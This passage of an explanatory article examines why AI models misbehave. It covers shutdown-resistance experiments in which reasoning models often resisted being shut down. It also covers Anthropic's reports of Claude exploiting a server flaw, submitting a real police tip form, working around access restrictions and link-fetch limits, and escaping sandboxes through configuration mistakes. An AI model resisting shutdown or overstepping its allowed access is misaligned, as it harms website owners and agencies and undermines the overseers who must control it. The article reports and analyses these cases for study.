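Palisade agreed that the behavior comes largely from a drive to complete tasks, and said it had never claimed otherwise. But it disputed the extent to which clear instructions solve the problem. When it told OpenAI's reasoning models that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction, the models still often resisted. The Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own test and found it less effective than theirs, so even instructions with nearly the same meaning can have different effects.

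Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Whether models resisted depended partly on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, and on where it appeared. They were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers usually put general rules, than in the user's message. Different models given the same prompt also resisted at very different rates, so the wording can't be the whole cause.

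### Unintended actions on real websites

It is harder to identify causes when the failure occurs outside a planned experiment. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude had taken on real systems:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
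- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

These categories describe what Claude did and, in most cases, the obstacle or weakness involved. An investigator can establish that much from logs. Explaining why the model continued when it should have stopped takes more inference. It may have misunderstood the limits of its task, known them and ignored them, or learned from rewards in training that finishing matters most.

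One of the forms went to a police department. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about a homicide that said "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields empty. The tip's text fits several causes. The model may have taken the website for a test page or treated submitting the form as part of its job. Rerunning the task on a copy of the site, once with a clear notice that the page is real and once with an instruction not to submit anything, would help distinguish these causes.

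The agent's environment may also be a cause. IANS reports that Anthropic has restricted some internet access during testing. This should prevent many such actions whatever the model's reasons were, so its success would not show what those reasons were. Anthropic believes that the earlier cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. By the counterfactual test, the faulty setup was therefore a cause. The models' willingness to attack was also a cause, since a model that refused would have done no harm with the same connection.

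A wider check found the same mixture of causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a scan of recent internal tests for models that had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. In tests that used the company's own sandbox tools, the scan found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach outside systems, but it did find several configuration mistakes that models had used.

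Outside researchers can examine Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5 incident because the company published the transcript. For the October cases, Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the omissions make it hard for anyone else to rebuild the tasks and test why Claude acted as it did.
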